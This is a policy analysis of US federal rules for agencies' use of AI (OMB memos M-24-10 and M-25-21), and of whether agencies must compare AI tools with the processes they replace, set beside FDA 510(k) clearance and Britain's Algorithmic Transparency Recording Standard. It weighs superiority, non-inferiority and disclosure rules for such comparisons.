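In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB first set detailed conditions for agencies' use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. The memo covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment stating the system's purpose and expected benefit. OMB wanted the benefit expressed as a number that the agency could check after launch, such as a shorter wait or a lower cost. If that wasn't feasible, OMB wanted the agency to show instead that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies".

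Oddly, this meant that an agency had to consider the alternatives if it could say only that a chatbot would make callers happier, but not if it expected the chatbot to cut waiting times from 20 minutes to 15, even if a clearer web page would have cut them to ten. However, OMB also told agencies in M-24-10 not to use AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or if realistic tests did not show that it would deliver those benefits.

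In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merges the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI". The impact assessment must now give the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", whether or not the agency can quantify it, so the comparison applies more widely than before and has an explicit baseline. But the standard is lower. Agencies no longer have to argue that AI is better suited to the task, and OMB dropped the sentence about benefits that don't outweigh risks. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system if they can't adequately reduce its risks or don't follow the memo's minimum practices, which include testing, monitoring and a way to appeal.

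In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) are struck by how much of the 2024 memo survived the change of president. They find that the two memos cover largely the same AI systems. They think the two biggest changes are a more explicit focus on managing risk and less attention to bias. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, and Andrew Selbst is a law professor.

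### What an agency can leave out

AI counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit and government services. OMB presumes some uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding benefit claims and hiring federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if it concludes the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The rule does not require a comparison for uses outside the high-impact category.

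OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only human-written rules, so an agency that replaces its advisers with a fixed questionnaire does not have to write an assessment. It may have to write one if it replaces a fixed questionnaire with a chatbot.

For covered AI, OMB requires little. An agency can support the expected benefit with numbers or "qualitative analysis", and the analysis can concern costs, customer experience or other good outcomes. OMB sets no minimum result. It tells agencies to have a plan for withdrawing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. Agencies also only have to support an expected benefit, and expectations can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed.

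The comparison can be read narrowly because the phrase about existing processes comes at the end of a list of costs, customer experience and "expected positive outcomes". Most readers would take it to apply to the whole list, but an agency could argue that it applies only to the last item.

Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices through pilots and waivers. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices "where practicable". The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and can't block the launch. The agency must publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions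 about which uses are high-impact, but it doesn't have to publish the assessments.

An agency could comply using only user ratings as evidence of benefit, as in this invented example. An online questionnaire that tells people whether they qualify for a federal housing loan misleads three users in every 100. The agency wants to replace it with a chatbot that misleads eight in every 100. It asks 500 people to try both, and they rate the chatbot 4.4 out of 5 and the questionnaire 3.6. OMB defines customer experience as the public's perceptions of an interaction and overall satisfaction with it, so the agency can enter those ratings as its expected benefit compared with the existing process. It then describes the data and the privacy risks, lists the costs, attaches the reviewer's comments and has an official sign to accept the risk.

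The agency must also test the chatbot before launch, in a way that reflects real outcomes, and a careful test would reveal the 8% error rate. But it doesn't have to measure the questionnaire's 3% error rate, and without that figure the reviewer can't tell that the new tool is worse. If 200,000 people a year use the service, the switch misleads 10,000 more people a year. Some will wrongly believe that they don't qualify and never apply, so they will have no decision to appeal, and they may give the chatbot a good rating.

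### How agencies read "a principal basis"

The agency in that example might avoid the assessment by pointing out that a loan officer makes the final decision. Agencies often reason this way. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses in their 2025 inventories as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and many cited the "principal basis" test as the reason. Friedler told FedScoop that the wording makes little technical sense because AI usually informs a person within a larger process. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

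OMB's text gives some support to both sides. A footnote in M-25-21 allows AI to contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. But OMB warns that AI can be labeled high-impact even with human oversight, and says agencies should understand the risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision.

According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic behind the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision.

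This reasoning depends on how independent the review is. In the SUV experiment, people who got one wrong answer from the language model followed it every time. An experienced hiring official with the application in hand is in a better position, but someone who reads 200 AI summaries in a day may not open many of the applications. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that adding AI to human judgement leads to better outcomes. He may be right, but under OPM's reading, agencies don't have to write the assessment in which they would compare those outcomes with the old ones.

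### After the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to follow the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. The main evidence of progress is the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, of which 445 (about 12%) were high-impact. In those inventories, which predate the deadline, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk.

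FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which also runs health services, had 90 high-impact uses in operation by April. Differences in the two departments' work can't fully explain a gap this large, and FedScoop found in 2025 that agencies' methods for deciding what is high-impact varied in complexity.

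For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor had paused or dropped every use that fell short. The Department of Energy relabelled its two high-impact uses in operation, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. The independent review of NASA's one high-impact use was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

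Homeland Security published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. The department's border agency had downgraded a tool that checks travellers' identities without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it previously filled in. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. The department voluntarily raised an airport screening tool to high-impact, but marked the required appeal process as not applicable. It generally completed the missing fields for its other high-impact uses.

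These entries record whether an agency has written an assessment, but not what the agency found. No agency appears to have published an assessment that compares an AI system's errors with those of the process it replaced, though some may have made good comparisons privately. Outsiders cannot tell whether the clause about existing processes has stopped or changed any project.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, does not seem to have checked in either of two audits whether agencies were comparing AI with existing processes. In one, it found that the Small Business Administration had published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024 and issued its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In the other, GAO asked OMB that same month for more guidance on evaluating AI models and setting performance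 metrics, as ExecutiveGov reported. That guidance would help agencies make comparisons.

In December 2025, OMB issued another memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House, 2025), which covers language models that agencies buy. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, the models must give accurate, evidence-based answers, admit uncertainty and stay politically neutral. The memo sets a standard for accuracy but doesn't require agencies to compare a model with whatever they used before. Agencies still apply M-25-21, as OPM did in August.

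### Medical devices and a British form

US medical device law has required a comparison with an older product since 1976. A company that wants to sell a device of moderate risk usually asks the FDA for *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law. It picks a device already legally on the market, called the *predicate*, and must show that its own device is *substantially equivalent*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA reviews this evidence before the company can sell the device, which is a much stronger check than having an AI system reviewed by someone inside the agency that wants to use it.

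The weakness is that a company can choose a predicate that was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products that nobody ever tested in patients. Schumi and Wittes describe this problem in drug trials as biocreep. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that a test of equivalence can't serve as a test of safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the system, but the FDA still uses it.

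The predicate is also a product, and often not the comparison that matters most to patients. A new AI tool for reading scans can win clearance by matching an earlier AI tool, but that match doesn't show whether either tool improves on a doctor reading the scan without help.

Instead of requiring a test, Britain's government has central departments describe the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template has fields for the process that came before the tool and the non-algorithmic alternatives the department considered. The government publishes the completed records online. Departments can fill in both fields with a sentence or two, because they don't have to give an error rate for the tool or the old process.

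| | Compared with | Result needed | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (2024) | Alternative strategies, if the agency can't quantify the benefit | AI is "better suited" | A reviewer inside the agency | A list of uses, with summaries of waivers and determinations |
| M-25-21 (2025) | Existing agency processes | None | A reviewer inside the agency | A list of uses, with summaries of waivers and determinations |
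| 510(k) clearance | An older device | As safe and effective | The FDA | The decision, usually with a summary of the evidence |
| British form | The previous process and non-algorithmic alternatives | None | The department and the team that publishes the record | The completed form |

### Who wants a requirement, and who doesn't

The US debate is mostly about the whole package of testing, assessment and appeals, and rarely about the comparison with existing processes. Some of the arguments apply to the comparison more strongly than others.

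Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, wants agencies to apply the package more widely. He told FedScoop that without it, agencies have no way to validate how some of their riskiest tools perform, and that the public bears the potential harm. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments and inventories build public trust. Bean and colleagues come closest to asking for a comparison, since they want developers and regulators to test health chatbots with human users before deployment.

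The best reason to require the comparison is that the people harmed by a bad tool often had no say in adopting it. An applicant for a federal loan, for example, can't apply for it elsewhere. M-24-10 addressed this by requiring agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of AI decisions that affected their rights and deal with a human instead. OMB dropped that provision in 2025, except for pilots, so people now depend more on agencies choosing good tools.

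People are also bad at noticing when a tool is working badly, as participants in the SUV experiment and the METR trial were. If the people closest to a tool can't see its faults, complaints and ratings won't reveal them, but counting errors on both tools will.

Opponents mainly object to the delay, because if the AI is better, testing keeps people on the worse tool for longer. When OMB issued M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for much of the government's growing gap in AI adoption (White House release, 2025). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argued in the August memo that not using AI may be making hiring less efficient and lowering its quality.

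How much this matters depends on how soon anyone would notice a bad choice. Suppose the new tool has a probability p of being better than the old one, and would otherwise be worse by the same amount. Testing takes T weeks, during which the old tool stays. If the agency skips the test and the new tool is worse, it stays in use for D weeks before someone notices. Waiting then costs pT on average and switching untested costs (1 − p)D, so testing first is the better choice when

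**p < D ÷ (D + T)**

A test like the Oxford trial takes about ten weeks. If a bad triage chatbot would go unnoticed for a year, testing first is worthwhile unless the agency is more than 84% sure that the chatbot is better. If errors showed up within two weeks, that threshold would fall to 17%. The objection about delay is therefore strong where mistakes show up quickly and weak in triage, benefits and search, where they can stay hidden for years. The formula leaves out the cost of the test and assumes that the test gives the right answer.

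Another objection is that an older tool may handle few cases, so matching its accuracy is the wrong goal. Dhruv Jain has raised this point about the new voice assistants, and it is a good reason to measure coverage as well as errors. But only a comparison can show how many extra cases the new system handles well, so the objection is about how to design the requirement.

Valerie Wirtschafter, an AI researcher at the Brookings Institution, and others worry about how fast AI is advancing. Brookings points out that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. M-25-21 already requires agencies to update their assessments after significant changes to a system. If the tool works without a human user, an agency can store the old process's results, as a team could with test generators, and run only the new model for each update.

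Companies also appeal to customer choice. Amazon reported that few early customers went back to the old Alexa, and regulators have less reason to test a product that people are free to leave. This argument works for a music player, but not when people can't judge what they are choosing or can't go back, as will be the case for Google Assistant users after August 2027.

OMB's rule also raises a fairness problem, because it applies to AI but not to tools that follow fixed rules, and most existing tools never passed a similar test. A poor questionnaire can stay in use because nobody ever had to justify it. Measuring both tools on the same cases would address this, since the results can just as easily show that the existing tool is worse.

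### Requiring the new system to be better

A superiority rule would let a generative system replace a tool only if tests showed it was better. This rule would have stopped all three chatbots in the Oxford trial from replacing people's usual sources, and allowed Xiaomi's model to replace its rules.

The rule is too strict for general use. NOAA's AI ensemble is so much cheaper to run than the physics ensemble that it would be a reasonable choice even if its forecasts were only as good. Drug regulators don't generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones. The rule would also be hard to apply to systems with mixed results. ECMWF's AI ensemble forecasts temperature better than the physics ensemble but wind speed worse. It would fail if the rule required improvement on every measure, but almost any system would pass if one were enough.

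Requiring superiority makes most sense when the change removes something the tests don't measure. Commonwealth Bank's customers would have lost the chance to speak to a person first, and an applicant who deals with a chatbot may lose the chance for an official to notice that their case is unusual. Gains elsewhere could justify the loss, but the organisation should have to show them.

### Requiring the new system to be no worse

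A non-inferiority rule is less demanding than one that requires improvement, and it addresses the worry that a replacement will make things worse without anyone noticing. Whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance how much worse the replacement may perform, how to measure performance and which cases to test.

The rule can meet the coverage objection by requiring the test only on cases the incumbent can answer. In the invented search example, the generative system would fail the test on the questions the older tool could also answer. The company could still use it for the other questions, where the fair baseline is what people find on their own from the list of links. The rule would therefore push the company towards the hybrid system.

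Setting the margin is harder. At a 5% error rate, ruling out a one-point rise takes thousands of cases, which Google can easily test but a small agency can't. With 300 cases per system, the agency could rule out only a five-point rise, a margin that would let the AI system's error rate double. Regulators could allow wider margins where a wrong answer does little harm and pool cases across agencies where it does a lot. Agencies that buy similar chatbots could share one test.

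A test with human participants would cost little for a product with millions of users. At the Oxford trial's rates, paying enough participants to rule out a five-point loss in triage scores would cost around £3,650, though staff would cost far more.

The main danger, as the device system shows, is that each product only has to match the last. The hurricane center avoids this by keeping CLIPER5 as a fixed baseline, and a non-inferiority rule could likewise name the original tool and store its results. The rule would also need a minimum standard, because matching a symptom checker as inaccurate as K Health would not show that an AI system is accurate enough to use.

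The rule can't work where nobody knows the right answer. An agency that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, has no list of the people it should have hired. It could compare how consistently AI and human reviewers rank the same applications, or track how well the people it hires perform, but it wouldn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Requiring only that the comparison be public

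A disclosure rule would leave the decision to the company or agency, which would have to name the tool being replaced, say what it measured on both that tool and the AI system, and publish both results, or state plainly that it had not compared them. Google's claim that AI Overviews were "on par" with featured snippets would then have come with two accuracy rates and the number of queries. Amazon would have had to publish how often alarms failed on each version of Alexa, or say that it didn't know.

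Disclosure adds little burden and no delay, which answers Kupor and Barbaccia's objections. It also suits cases where results are mixed or there is no agreed margin, because readers can judge for themselves how much harm an error does.

The federal inventories are already a disclosure rule, and they show the weakness of relying on disclosure. Agencies left fields blank, relabelled their systems or marked a requirement as not applicable, with little consequence. Still, because the January version was public, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology could point out that the border agency had since deleted its risk information. Disclosure gives auditors, journalists and rival suppliers something to check, but it does little for people who have to use the tool anyway.

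The three versions suit different situations. Disclosure is a small enough burden to require for any generative system that replaces a tool many people rely on. A non-inferiority rule is worth the burden where a wrong answer can do serious harm and the people affected can't easily go elsewhere, as in medical triage, benefits and emergency calls. A general superiority rule would block too many cheap, adequate tools.

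The federal government could test a stricter comparison rule on its own agencies first, because OMB can change a memo without waiting for Congress. The memo would need to ask for the error rates of both the AI and the existing process on the same cases, accept customer experience only as an additional measure, and require agencies to publish the results. The rule would also affect companies through their contracts. Brookings found that contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, and Friedler and Selbst note that a companion memo, M-25-22, already requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with the minimum practices. A supplier that had to produce the comparison for one federal customer could show it to every other buyer.

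Extending the rule to products that companies sell directly to the public would need legislation, or action by a regulator that already has the authority. A law would also have to define what counts as replacing a tool. Google visibly removed Assistant from phones, but featured snippets gradually became less common as Overviews spread. A company could avoid the rule by phasing out the old tool without announcing its removal.

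The pilot exemption is the easiest part of the memo to improve. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were in pilot or earlier stages. During a pilot, the old process is usually still running and the staff who know it are still there, so it is easier to measure then than it will be later. OMB could require each pilot to record how often the existing process gets the same cases wrong, while keeping pilots exempt from the memo's other requirements.
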